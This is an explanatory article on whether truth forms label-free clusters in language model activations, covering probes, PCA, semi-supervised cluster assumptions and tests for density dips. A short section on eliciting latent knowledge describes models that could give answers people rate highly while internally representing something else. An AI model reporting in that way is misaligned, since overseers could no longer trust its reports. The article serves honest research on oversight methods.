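# Whether true and false statements form separate clusters in language model activations

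## What would it mean for truth to form a cluster?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which contain much information about the sentence's meaning. Researchers have found that these activations often differ systematically between true and false statements, so a very simple classifier can tell the two apart.

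A separate question is whether true and false statements also form two groups, with few statements in between. This matters for semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Many of its methods rely on the cluster assumption, that examples in the same dense group share a label. If true and false statements fit that assumption, someone could find the boundary between them from the shape of the data, with few labels or none.

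"Truth" in this work mostly means the factual correctness of a plain statement. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, excludes answers to questions, insincere opinions and falsehoods that a user has asked for. Marks and Tegmark also concede that they cannot distinguish truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed, because their statements are simple and uncontroversial.

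### From a sentence to a vector

A model first splits the statement "The city of Paris is in France." into eight tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this case they are the seven words and the full stop. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that every layer adds two things to the list at each position. One comes from attention, which gathers information from that position and earlier ones. The other comes from a small network that works on the position by itself. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and points out that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

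An activation vector is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. The Paris statement therefore yields 256 vectors, or a little over a million numbers. A typical study of truth keeps only the vector at the final full stop in one chosen layer.

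Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, which explains the choice of position. The model's vectors for "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Paris is in Japan." are identical up to and including the word "in". A difference in truth can therefore appear only at the last two positions, the country name and the period. The country name is less suitable because Marks and Tegmark sometimes found that statements grouped there by their last word, with one cluster for "China" containing both true and false statements.

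They also had experimental grounds for using the full stop. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced the model's vectors, one at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. The swaps that pushed the answer towards "TRUE" were at the city name, the last tokens of the prompt, and the end of the statement, including its full stop. The effect at the end of the statement suggests that the model stores information there about the statement as a whole. Researchers usually take the vectors from a layer near the middle of the model. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe and finds that accuracy peaks in the middle layers for every model and dataset it covers.

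### Reading a property with a linear probe

Each statement is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe is a classifier that divides that space with one flat boundary. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, because probes measure a network in many places without changing it.

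The version that Poulis and colleagues use subtracts the average vector μ from the statement's vector h, multiplies each of the resulting numbers by a weight, adds up the products and squashes the sum into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The boundary lies where the weighted sum is zero. Training on labelled statements sets the weights w, and the direction of w is the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark also try a method that needs no optimisation, in which w is the mean of the true vectors minus the mean of the false ones.

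A probe's accuracy on its training statements means little. Poulis and colleagues train on 1,116 statements about cities, and a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can almost always separate that many points perfectly, even if the labels are random. The better measure is held-out accuracy, the share of statements outside the training set that the probe classifies correctly. Poulis and colleagues set aside 478 statements to measure it.

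Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gets 0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it equals 1 whenever every true statement scores higher than every false one, whether the gap between the two groups is wide or narrow.

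### Looking at the data without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) does not use labels. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first direction is the vector a of length 1 that maximises aᵀSa, where S is the covariance matrix of the data. Plotting the first two components gives the two-dimensional projection that preserves the most variation.

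Groups in a dataset can separate along a direction that accounts for little of the variation. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give an example using nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, which may have come from more than one species of early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variation and corresponds to overall size. The second accounts for 16.7% and corresponds to shape, specifically a tooth's length relative to its height and width. The plot shows a compact group low on the second component and a broader group higher up, which the palaeontologists interpret as different animals. Truth can likewise be perfectly readable from a model's activations even if it has low salience, meaning that it accounts for very little of their variation.

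### Four claims

People who say that a model "separates" true from false may mean any of these:

1. A probe trained with labels can read truth from the activations.
2. True and false statements separate along the directions in which the activations vary most.
3. A thinly populated gap lies between the true statements and the false ones.
4. That gap is the most prominent division in the data, so a method without labels would find it.

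The list runs from modest to ambitious claims, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones, because a gap can lie along a direction in which activations vary little. Four invented datasets illustrate the differences. Each statement is represented by two numbers instead of 4,096. Half the statements are true, the values are spread evenly over the ranges shown, and the first number is unrelated to truth.

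| Dataset | First number, all statements | Second number, true | Second number, false | Variation along the second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 to 10 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 1% |
| B | −1 to 1 | 0 to 10 | −10 to 0 | 99% |
| C | −11 to −9, or 9 to 11 | 1 to 2 | −2 to −1 | 2% |
| D | −1 to 1 | 9 to 11 | −11 to −9 | over 99% |

Dataset A fills a long, low strip, and the boundary between true and false runs along its length. A probe that uses only the second number classifies every statement correctly. Without the labels, however, the strip shows no sign of a boundary. The first principal component runs from one end of the strip to the other, and true and false statements are mixed all the way along it, so only claim 1 holds for this dataset.

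Claim 1 has good support in real models, at least on simple statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that reached 94% on unseen statements from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. A probe can succeed when the model's answers are useless. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters was asked to judge candidate statements against premises. It answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials and was wrong in half of them, while a probe trained on its activations with labels got 89.8% right. The wording of the statements does not explain such results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words alone and found them close to chance on most truth datasets. When the training statements compared numbers and the test statements translated Spanish words, the wording classifier scored 0.49, while Marks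 and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97 on the two larger LLaMA-2 models.

Dataset B is the same strip turned upright, so truth now accounts for most of the variation. The points fill the column evenly, but plotting true and false statements in different colours makes them look like two groups. A method without labels could cut the column at its average and classify every statement correctly, but only because half the statements are true. If a fifth were true, the boundary between true and false would be at 6, while the cut would still be at 0 and would mislabel three statements in ten. This weakness doesn't show up in balanced datasets, such as those of Poulis and colleagues. The PCA plots in which Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements separate are mainly evidence for claim 2, and need closer inspection before they count as evidence for anything more.

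The points in dataset C form four clumps at the corners of a long rectangle, with a gap where no statement has a second number between −1 and 1. The boundary runs through this low-density band, and the clusters are the high-density regions. In real data the band would rarely be empty, but it only needs to be sparsely populated. *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (2015) treats dense clusters and a low-density boundary as equivalent descriptions. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) explains that if clusters are dense regions, a boundary that separates them has to pass through a sparse one.

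Yet a method that looks for two groups in dataset C will miss truth entirely. Suppose the first number reflects topic, with cities on the left and Spanish vocabulary on the right. The gap between topics is 18 units wide and the gap between true and false statements is 2, so the method will group the statements by topic, and half the statements in each group will be true. It would do much better if it looked for four groups, because the statements in each clump are either all true or all false. Labeling one statement per clump would then be enough to label the rest.

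Dataset D has only one wide gap, so a search for two groups separates the true statements from the false ones. The search doesn't show which group is which, but one reliable label would be enough to tell.

Researchers who describe "clusters" do not always specify which of these pictures they mean. Poulis and colleagues report that true and false statements form clearly separable clusters for simple facts about cities, but that the activations become almost indistinguishable when a statement requires counting over a longer list. One axis of their plots is the direction of the trained probe, so the plots can show a gap along that direction but are not evidence that someone without labels would have looked there.

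### Why it matters whether the boundary needs labels

The distinction matters most for questions whose answers people cannot check, unlike city locations, which anyone can look up. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) argues that ordinary training can lead a model to give false answers, because a model trained to imitate human text may repeat human misconceptions, and one trained to produce answers that people rate highly may make errors that the raters cannot detect. The model might still represent the right answer internally.

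A labelled probe is of limited help there, because its labels come from the same fallible people. Paul Christiano and colleagues called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the problem as wanting a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, when one may get a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The human simulator fits the judges' labels better than the direct translator does wherever the judges are wrong.

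One way around this is to train a probe on easy questions and hope it also works on hard ones. If there were a prominent gap between true and false statements, a researcher could instead collect activations for the hard questions, without labeled answers, and look for a sparse region between two dense ones. Even a less prominent gap would be useful, because a researcher could check whether the boundary of a probe trained on easy questions still passes through a sparse region when the questions are hard.

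All of this assumes that the gap separates true statements from false ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain features that are more salient to the model than truth and that people can't detect. A method without labels could then find two clearly separated groups that have nothing to do with truth, on questions where nobody could notice the error.

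## What does the cluster assumption require?

Unlabelled examples show which inputs are common and which are rare. They can help a classifier only if this distribution of inputs is related to the labels. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), the opening chapter of a textbook by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, states the condition in terms of p(x), which describes how thickly the data lie around a point x, and p(y|x), the probability of label y for an input at x. Knowledge of p(x) has to be useful for inferring p(y|x). Otherwise the unlabelled data bring no improvement and may make the classifier worse. The cluster assumption is one way of connecting the two quantities.

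### Smoothness, clusters and sparse boundaries

All classification relies on some form of smoothness, meaning that nearby points tend to have similar labels. Without it, a finite training set would provide no information about new points. In the semi-supervised version, two points that are close together in a high-density region should have similar labels. Because this applies to each pair of neighbours in turn, distant points should also have similar labels if a path through a high-density region connects them. Points separated by a sparse region may have different labels even if they are fairly close.

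If a cluster is a set of points joined by paths through dense regions, the cluster assumption follows, which is that points in the same cluster usually share a label. Low-density separation is the same assumption stated in terms of the boundary between classes. The boundary should pass through sparse regions, because a boundary through a dense region would split a cluster between two classes. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) expresses this as a condition on the input density p(x), which should be small wherever the probability of a label is 0.5.

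The textbook's example is telling handwritten zeros from ones. A digit on the boundary between the two would look like a very elongated zero, and people rarely write those. The equivalent for truth might be a statement that the model can't evaluate. Such statements are probably rare in a list of capital cities and common in a list of obscure facts, so the assumption could hold for the first list and fail for the second.

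### Two labels and a thousand points

Suppose a researcher reduces each statement to one number. Of a thousand unlabelled statements, half are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and half between 6 and 10. The researcher has labels for only two other statements, a false one at 4 and a true one at 10.

With only the two labels, the natural boundary is halfway between them, at 7. If truth actually changes in the gap, this boundary mislabels the true statements between 6 and 7, which are an eighth of all the statements. The unlabelled points give a reason to move the boundary into the gap, to 5, which removes every error.

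If the points and the two labels stay the same but truth changes at 8, in the middle of the right-hand group, the boundary at 7 still mislabels an eighth of the statements, while the boundary at 5 mislabels a quarter. Using the unlabelled data therefore removes all the errors in the earlier case and doubles them in this one, and the researcher cannot tell the two cases apart from the data seen so far. More unlabelled points would only confirm that the gap exists, but one more label, for a statement at 7, would show which case holds. *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* acknowledges that the cluster assumption is difficult to verify with few labels, which is a problem because people turn to it when labels are scarce.

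The cluster assumption can fail even if each class forms a single hump. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) consider data drawn from two bell curves, one for each class. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 2 apart, the best boundary is halfway between the centres and classifies about 84% of the points correctly. The two curves add up to one broad hump, and the best boundary runs through its densest point, so a method that looks for a sparse region would put the boundary almost anywhere else.

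If one curve is twice as wide as the other and their centres are 4 apart, a dip appears, but away from the best boundary. Cutting at the dip produces about a quarter more errors than cutting at the best boundary. With less regular humps, Ben-David, Lu and Pál get twice as many errors as the best boundary gives. One hump per class is therefore not enough to make a low-density boundary a good one; the humps must also overlap very little.

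### Searching for a sparse region

A support vector machine places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest labelled examples on either side. The transductive support vector machine, an idea that goes back to Vapnik and Sterin in 1977, keeps it away from the unlabelled examples as well. In its usual form, it chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b)) + C* Σⱼ max(0, 1 − |w · xⱼ + b|)

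Minimising the first term widens the margin around the boundary. The sum over i covers the labelled examples, with yᵢ equal to 1 or −1, and penalises any that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. The sum over j covers the unlabelled examples. Their correct side is unknown, so each one's penalty depends only on its distance from the boundary. C and C* set the weights of the two sums.

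The unlabelled term makes the problem hard to solve because each unlabelled point can avoid the penalty on either side of the boundary, so there are many boundaries that no small adjustment improves. A common procedure is to train on the labelled examples, use the result to label the others, then retrain on everything and repeat the labelling and retraining. Chapelle and Zien, in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, instead adjust the boundary by gradient descent. Either procedure can reach a bad boundary if it starts from a bad position.

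Minimum density hyperplanes use the idea more literally. For a boundary with direction v (a vector of length 1) and position b, the method projects all n points onto v and estimates how densely the projections lie around b:

I(v, b) = 1/(nh√(2π)) · Σᵢ exp(−(b − v · xᵢ)² / (2h²))

Each point contributes a small bell curve of width h, so I is large when many projections lie near b. The method searches for the v and b that minimize I. This requires only a one-dimensional density estimate, even if each point has thousands of coordinates.

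An unrestricted search would put the boundary far outside the data, where the density is almost zero and every point is on the same side. *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* therefore limits b to within α standard deviations of the average projection. A small α favours even splits and may exclude the real gap, while a large α may let the method separate only a few outliers from the rest. As h shrinks towards zero, the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, so the method is closely related to the support vector machine.

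Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Low-Density Separators*, proved that some simple procedures find the sparsest place to cut the data as the sample grows. For points on a line, one such procedure cuts in the middle of the widest gap between neighbouring points. They also proved that no procedure can guarantee a given precision from a fixed number of points for every distribution. However large the sample, the real dip in density may be too narrow or too shallow to show.

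### How fast the error falls

Rigollet (2007) makes "high density" precise in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* by fixing a density level λ and keeping only the points where the density p(x) is at least λ. These points form connected regions T₁, T₂ and so on. The formal cluster assumption is that the more probable label is the same everywhere within each region. Lowering λ includes more points and can join regions together, which makes the assumption more demanding.

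An island may contain some examples with the other label. Rigollet measures how decisive its majority is with

δⱼ = ∫ |2p(true|x) − 1| p(x) dx, taken over Tⱼ

δⱼ equals the cluster's share of the data if every example in the cluster has the same label, and 0 if each example is equally likely to be labeled true or false.

Rigollet's classifier takes a majority vote among the labelled examples on each island. His theorem concerns the excess error, which is the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, and counts only the part that occurs on the islands. If the learner knows the islands and every δⱼ is either 0 or at least δ, the expected excess error after n labels is at most

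2e^(−nδ²/2)

For two pure islands with half the data each, δ is ½ and the bound is 2e^(−n/8), so five or six extra labels halve it. In supervised learning, excess error typically falls at a rate between n^(−1/2) and n^(−1), so halving it takes two to four times as many labels. If each of the two islands has a majority of only 75% throughout, δ drops to ¼ and reaching the same bound takes four times as many labels as with pure islands.

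In practice the learner has to find the clusters using m unlabelled points, and the resulting error falls only as a power of m. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, conclude that the number of unlabelled points must grow exponentially with the number of labelled points for the error to keep falling exponentially. The clusters must also lie a minimum distance apart and contain no thin strips. Unlabelled data do not speed up learning in the regions between clusters, and Rigollet suggests that a classifier with few labels might decline to answer there.

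A bigger obstacle for activation vectors is the number of dimensions, d. With a standard density estimate, Rigollet's error in locating the islands shrinks roughly as m^(−γβ/(2β+d)), where β describes how smooth the density is and γ how sharply it crosses the level λ. For β = 2, γ = 1 and 4,096 dimensions, halving that error would take about 2^2050 times as many points. The theorem shows why clusters would be valuable, but it doesn't provide a usable method for raw activations. A practical method has to work with a few directions at a time or rely on the textbook's manifold assumption, that the data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions.

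Castelli and Cover had found a similar exponential effect in the 1990s under stronger assumptions. In their setting, the learner knows the shapes of the two class distributions, p₁ and p₂, but not which shape belongs to which class or how common each class is. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, summarise the result. With u unlabelled and l labelled examples, the excess error is of the order of

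1/u + e^(−Dl), where D = −log(2√(η(1 − η)) ∫ √(p₁(x)p₂(x)) dx)

Here η is the share of one class, and the integral measures how much the two distributions overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. Take two equally common bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If their centres are 2 apart, each additional label multiplies the second term by about 0.61. If they are 4 apart, the factor is 0.14. When the distributions do not overlap, a single label is enough. This is why the literature describes labelled examples as exponentially more valuable than unlabelled ones, once there are enough unlabelled examples to identify the groups.

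The result is sensitive to the assumed shapes. Sinha and Belkin show that if the real distributions differ from the assumed ones by a small amount ε, the excess error falls exponentially only until it reaches about ε. After that it falls as 1/√l, and more unlabelled examples do not restore the exponential rate.

### When unlabelled data cannot help

Suppose one set of parameters determines which inputs occur, and another set, chosen independently, determines how labels depend on inputs. Mey and Loog recount a proof by Seeger that in this case unlabelled inputs do not change a Bayesian learner's beliefs about the labelling rule. Even if the learner came to know the distribution of inputs, p(x), perfectly, it might predict labels no better than before.

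Ben-David, Lu and Pál studied how much perfect knowledge of p(x), the distribution of the inputs, helps when nothing is assumed about the labels. They proved that for a classifier that puts a single threshold on a line, and a smooth density, this knowledge reduces the number of labels needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor, such as 2. Knowing that the data form distinct clusters doesn't generally help more, because the labels may be unrelated to the clusters.

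Their conjecture that this holds for every kind of classifier turned out to be too broad. Mey and Loog describe specially constructed problems that a learner can solve only if it has unlabelled data. But they also cite a 2019 proof by Golovnev and colleagues that knowing p(x) gives essentially no advantage if the inputs are finite in number and any labelling of them is possible.

Ben-David, Lu and Pál also calculated that Rigollet's version of the assumption reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about d, the number of dimensions. This means no gain in one dimension, but a potentially large gain in 4,096. Their result is less favorable than Rigollet's because they allow islands where true and false statements are almost equally common, while his δ excludes them. Many labels are needed to tell which kind of statement is more common in such an island.

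*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2012) proposes a causal explanation of when the inputs carry information about the labels. It starts from the principle that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that produces the effect. For example, age, diet and smoking are possible causes of a disease, but knowing how common each combination is doesn't show which combinations make people ill. Symptoms are effects of the disease. A disease may produce its own cluster of symptoms, which patient records can reveal without any diagnoses.

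Unlabelled data should therefore help predict causes from effects, but not effects from causes. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this in results from three earlier studies, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) mentions similar findings for language processing.

Real inputs often include both causes and effects of the label. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, construct an example in which each input has two numbers, a cause of the label and an effect of it. The most obvious division in the data is between low and high values of the cause, but this division is unrelated to the label. Methods that look for a wide margin or for clusters split the data there and get about half the labels wrong. The classes are still easy to tell apart on a plot of the effect against the cause, because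 they follow different straight lines.

The causal argument of Schölkopf and colleagues assumes a single cause and a single effect with no hidden common cause. Truth in a language model doesn't fit this assumption. A statement's truth and its activation vector both depend on the statement's wording and on facts about the world, which reach the model through its training text, and neither directly causes the other. The argument therefore gives no clear prediction about whether unlabelled activations help, and this has to be tested by experiment.

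### Many pure groups, or two groups defined by truth

The cluster assumption allows each class to form several clusters. In dataset C, for example, each topic had one cluster of true statements and one of false statements. With ten topics, there might be 20 clusters. Each would be label-pure, meaning its statements are all true or all false, but someone would still have to find out which clusters were true.

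There are 2^K ways to label K pure groups as true or false, or more than a million for 20 groups. A researcher who can choose which statements to check needs one label per group. One who checks statements at random usually needs more, because some groups receive several labels before others receive any. Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, compare the task to collecting a full set of coupons. If the groups are equally large, the expected number of labels needed to reach every group is K(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/K), or about 72 for 20 groups and 519 for 100.

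Splitting the data finely enough also produces pure clusters, since a cluster with only one statement can't mix true and false. A finding of label-pure clusters therefore means little without the number of clusters. If there are almost as many clusters as statements, labelling one statement per cluster takes almost as much work as labelling every statement.

If truth itself defines the two main groups, as in dataset D, one reliable label is enough to identify which group contains the true statements. Topic and wording could still create smaller groups within each, but those wouldn't need their own labels. This version of the assumption is the one that matters for questions whose answers people can't check, because the one label can come from an easy question. With many pure groups, somebody has to supply a correct label for every group, including any that consist entirely of questions people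 can't check.

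## Does an accurate linear probe show that there is a gap?

An accurate linear probe does not show that there is a gap. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how models represent the positions of objects, makes this inference when it concludes from successful probing that the classes "form clusters". But a probe classifies all of Dataset A correctly, and that data fills a strip evenly, with no gap. Such an even strip is artificial. With more realistic data, we can work out how accurate a probe has to be before a gap becomes likely.

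### How many statements can a flat boundary split?

A probe in d dimensions has d weights and an offset b, which makes d + 1 adjustable numbers. To separate n labelled points, it is enough to solve

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i, where yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one

Fitting a linear probe exactly to the labels of n points in d dimensions means solving n equations in d + 1 unknowns (d weights and a bias). If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), a solution exists whatever the labels are. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements about Spanish vocabulary, and LLaMA-2-13B represents each as a vector of 5,120 numbers. Even if the labels were assigned by coin toss, a flat boundary would separate the statements labeled "true" from those labeled "false" perfectly.

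With more than d + 1 points in d dimensions, a flat boundary cannot produce every labelling. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, for N points in general position, the share of labellings it can produce equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The share falls to one half at 2(d + 1) points, or 10,242 points in 5,120 dimensions. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's theorem.

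Häberle and Bölcskei note that general position usually fails when data lie on structures with few dimensions, and that capacity then depends on the number of dimensions the data span. Researchers can also reduce the number of dimensions themselves. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of detecting made-up content in model outputs, fits its probe to the leading k principal components, which leaves k + 1 adjustable numbers. With k = 50, almost no random labelling of 354 statements would be separable.

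Plots of training data can mislead because the solution to these equations gives every training statement labeled "true" a score of exactly 1 and every one labeled "false" a score of exactly −1. A histogram of these scores would show two spikes with nothing in between, even if the labels were random. Evidence for a gap therefore has to come from held-out statements, where a probe trained on random labels is right about half the time.

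### The accuracy at which a dip appears

Suppose the held-out scores of true statements follow a bell curve (a Gaussian), those of false statements follow another of the same width, and the two kinds are equally common. Measure scores in standard deviations and let D be the distance between the two averages. The best threshold is halfway between them, D/2 from each, so

accuracy = Φ(D/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For AUROC, take the score of a random true statement minus that of a random false one. This difference has average D and standard deviation √2, so

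AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

Whether there is a dip depends on the curvature of the combined density at the midpoint, which is

(D²/4 − 1) · φ(D/2)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. If D is less than 2, the curvature is negative and the midpoint is the top of a single hump. If D is more than 2, it is positive and the midpoint is the bottom of a dip. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017) states the same rule: two equal bell curves have a single peak if and only if their averages are at most two standard deviations apart. At D = 2 the accuracy is 84% and the AUROC is 0.92.

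A dip that has only just appeared is hardly a gap. To measure its depth, compare the density at the boundary with the density at the average of either class. Both curves contribute φ(D/2) at the boundary, while at a class average one contributes φ(0) and the other φ(D). The ratio is

2e^(−D²/8) / (1 + e^(−D²/2))

| Accuracy | D | AUROC | Density at the boundary relative to a class average |
|---|---|---|---|
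| 80% | 1.7 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 84% | 2.0 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 0.965 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 3.3 | 0.990 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 0.9995 | 0.13 |

The boundary of a probe with 90% accuracy runs through a region almost as crowded as the middle of either class. The boundary looks like a sparsely populated band only when accuracy is around 99%. Small test sets make it hard to tell these cases apart. Marks and Tegmark hold out a fifth of each dataset, which is 71 of the 354 Spanish statements. A single error in 71 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 92% to almost 100%, so there could be anything from a shallow dip in density to an almost empty gap between the classes.

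These numbers are for one direction, but the same rule holds in the full activation space if the true and false vectors form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, proved that every peak then lies on the line between the two centres, μ₁ and μ₂, and that two peaks are possible only if

(μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁) > 4

where Σ is the covariance matrix of each cloud. The left side is D² for the best linear probe, whose weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₂ − μ₁). So in this case no second peak can be hiding in directions that the best probe ignores.

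Some published results are well below the threshold. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,999 question-and-answer pairs from a science exam along a direction estimated from 50 labelled questions. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average scores for right and wrong answers were 0.034 apart and the standard deviation was about 0.048, so D was about 0.7. The Gaussian formula predicts an AUROC of 0.691, and the measured value was 0.693. The direction carries information about correctness, but two bell curves this close together form a single hump.

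In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) trained probes on 14 models of up to about 3 billion parameters, using 250 pairs of true and false statements from CounterFact, a dataset of often obscure facts. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.903, which is below 0.92. On 45 pairs about common facts such as capitals and chemical symbols, a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 0.989, which would make scores about half as dense at the boundary as at either class's average. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 97% on Spanish vocabulary in the larger models, which would mean an even deeper dip. All of this assumes that each class's scores follow a bell curve, which a high AUROC doesn't establish.

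### When the scores are not two equal bell curves

Skewed scores can remove the dip. Suppose all true statements score above zero and all false ones below, but most score close to zero because the model has low confidence about them. The probe is then 100% accurate, even though the scores are densest at the boundary.

A gap can also exist when accuracy is mediocre. Suppose the two groups form bell curves six standard deviations apart, but the model represents the wrong truth value for a tenth of the statements, so they fall in the wrong group. The probe gets about 90% right. From that accuracy, the formula would predict a boundary density of 0.85, but the actual density is about 0.02. The clusters reflect which statements the model represents as true, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show that they exist.

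When one class is rarer than the other, its peak can disappear into the other's tail. According to *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023), a second peak appears at D = 3 only once the smaller class makes up about 20% of the data. If a tenth of the statements are true, a probe with D = 3 has an AUROC of 0.98 and is 97% accurate at the best threshold, but its scores have only one peak. At D = 4, the smaller class needs to make up only between 1% and 2% of the data for a second peak to appear.

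A difference in spread also increases the separation needed for two peaks. By Ray and Lindsay's formula, if one class is twice as spread out as the other, the averages must be more than 2.4 of the narrower class's standard deviations apart. In several dimensions, clouds of different shapes can produce more peaks than there are clouds. Ray and Lindsay constructed one pair of Gaussian clouds with three peaks in two dimensions and another with four peaks in three dimensions. The number of peaks therefore doesn't reliably indicate the number of classes.

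### A real gap that is not the most prominent one

In dataset C, a search for two groups separated the statements by topic instead of truth. We can work out when this happens by adding noise to that example. Suppose each statement is centered at 1 or −1 along one direction, depending on whether it is true, and at 2 or −2 along a perpendicular direction, depending on its topic. Every coordinate has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and all four combinations of truth and topic are equally common.

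The true and false averages are 2 apart, or ten standard deviations, so a probe trained on labels makes about one error in 3.5 million statements. But the variance is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04 along the truth direction and 2² + 0.2² = 4.04 along the topic direction, so the first principal component is the topic direction.

K-means clustering also splits the statements by topic. It places k centres and assigns each point to the nearest one, with the goal of minimising the average squared distance between points and their centres. With two centres, splitting by topic gives the lowest average, 1.08, while splitting by truth gives 4.08. Half the statements in each topic cluster are true.

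More generally, let truth be at ±a and topic at ±b, with the same noise s in every direction. The variances are a² + s² and b² + s², so truth is the first principal component only if a > b. With other features in the data, truth has to have more variance than every direction perpendicular to it. If a share q of the statements is true, the variance along the truth direction becomes 4q(1 − q)a² + s², so with a tenth of the statements true, a must be more than about 1.67 times b. The condition doesn't depend on the width of the gap relative to the noise, which determines the accuracy of the probe.

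The competing feature doesn't need a gap of its own. If we replace topic with a feature that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, PCA ranks it above truth because its variance, 2.25, is larger. K-means also splits the data at the middle of the bell curve, because that reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centers by 1.43, compared with 1 for splitting by truth.

A correlation between topic and truth can make such a failure look like partial success. If three quarters of the statements on one topic are true and a quarter of those on the other are, k-means still splits by topic, but its clusters match truth for 75% of the statements. Marks and Tegmark reduced this problem by building datasets in which topic and sentence structure vary little, which lowers b and makes it easier for truth to be the largest source of variation. A real collection of unlabelled questions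 would rarely be so uniform.

### Testing for a gap directly

Gaps in a plot can arise by chance. Ben-David and colleagues use Lévy's result that, if m points fall at random on an interval, the widest gap between neighbours is usually about (ln m)/m of the interval's length. For 354 points, that is almost six times the average spacing. A statistical test therefore has to determine whether a gap is wider than chance would produce.

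Hartigan's dip test is the most direct test for more than one peak. It starts from the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of scores at or below each value. If the distribution has a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, whereas two peaks produce a flat stretch between two steep ones. The dip statistic is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest single-peaked one. *Z-Dip* (2025) explains that researchers judge its significance by comparing it with the dips of same-size samples from a uniform distribution, the hardest single-peaked case to rule out. The test doesn't assume that the scores form bell curves or require researchers to choose how much to smooth them.

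However, the dip test can miss peaks of unequal size. *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026) describes data for which the dip test found no significant departure from a single peak (p = 0.234), but Silverman's test did (p < 0.002). Silverman's test measures how much smoothing it takes to merge the peaks into one.

Another approach is to fit one Gaussian and then a mixture of two, and compare the fits with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises the mixture for its extra parameters. The mixture can score better even when there is no gap, because two Gaussians less than two standard deviations apart form one hump, and two Gaussians can also fit a single skewed group better than one does. Ray and Lindsay fitted three Gaussians to measurements of Egyptian skulls from three periods, and the fitted mixture had only one peak.

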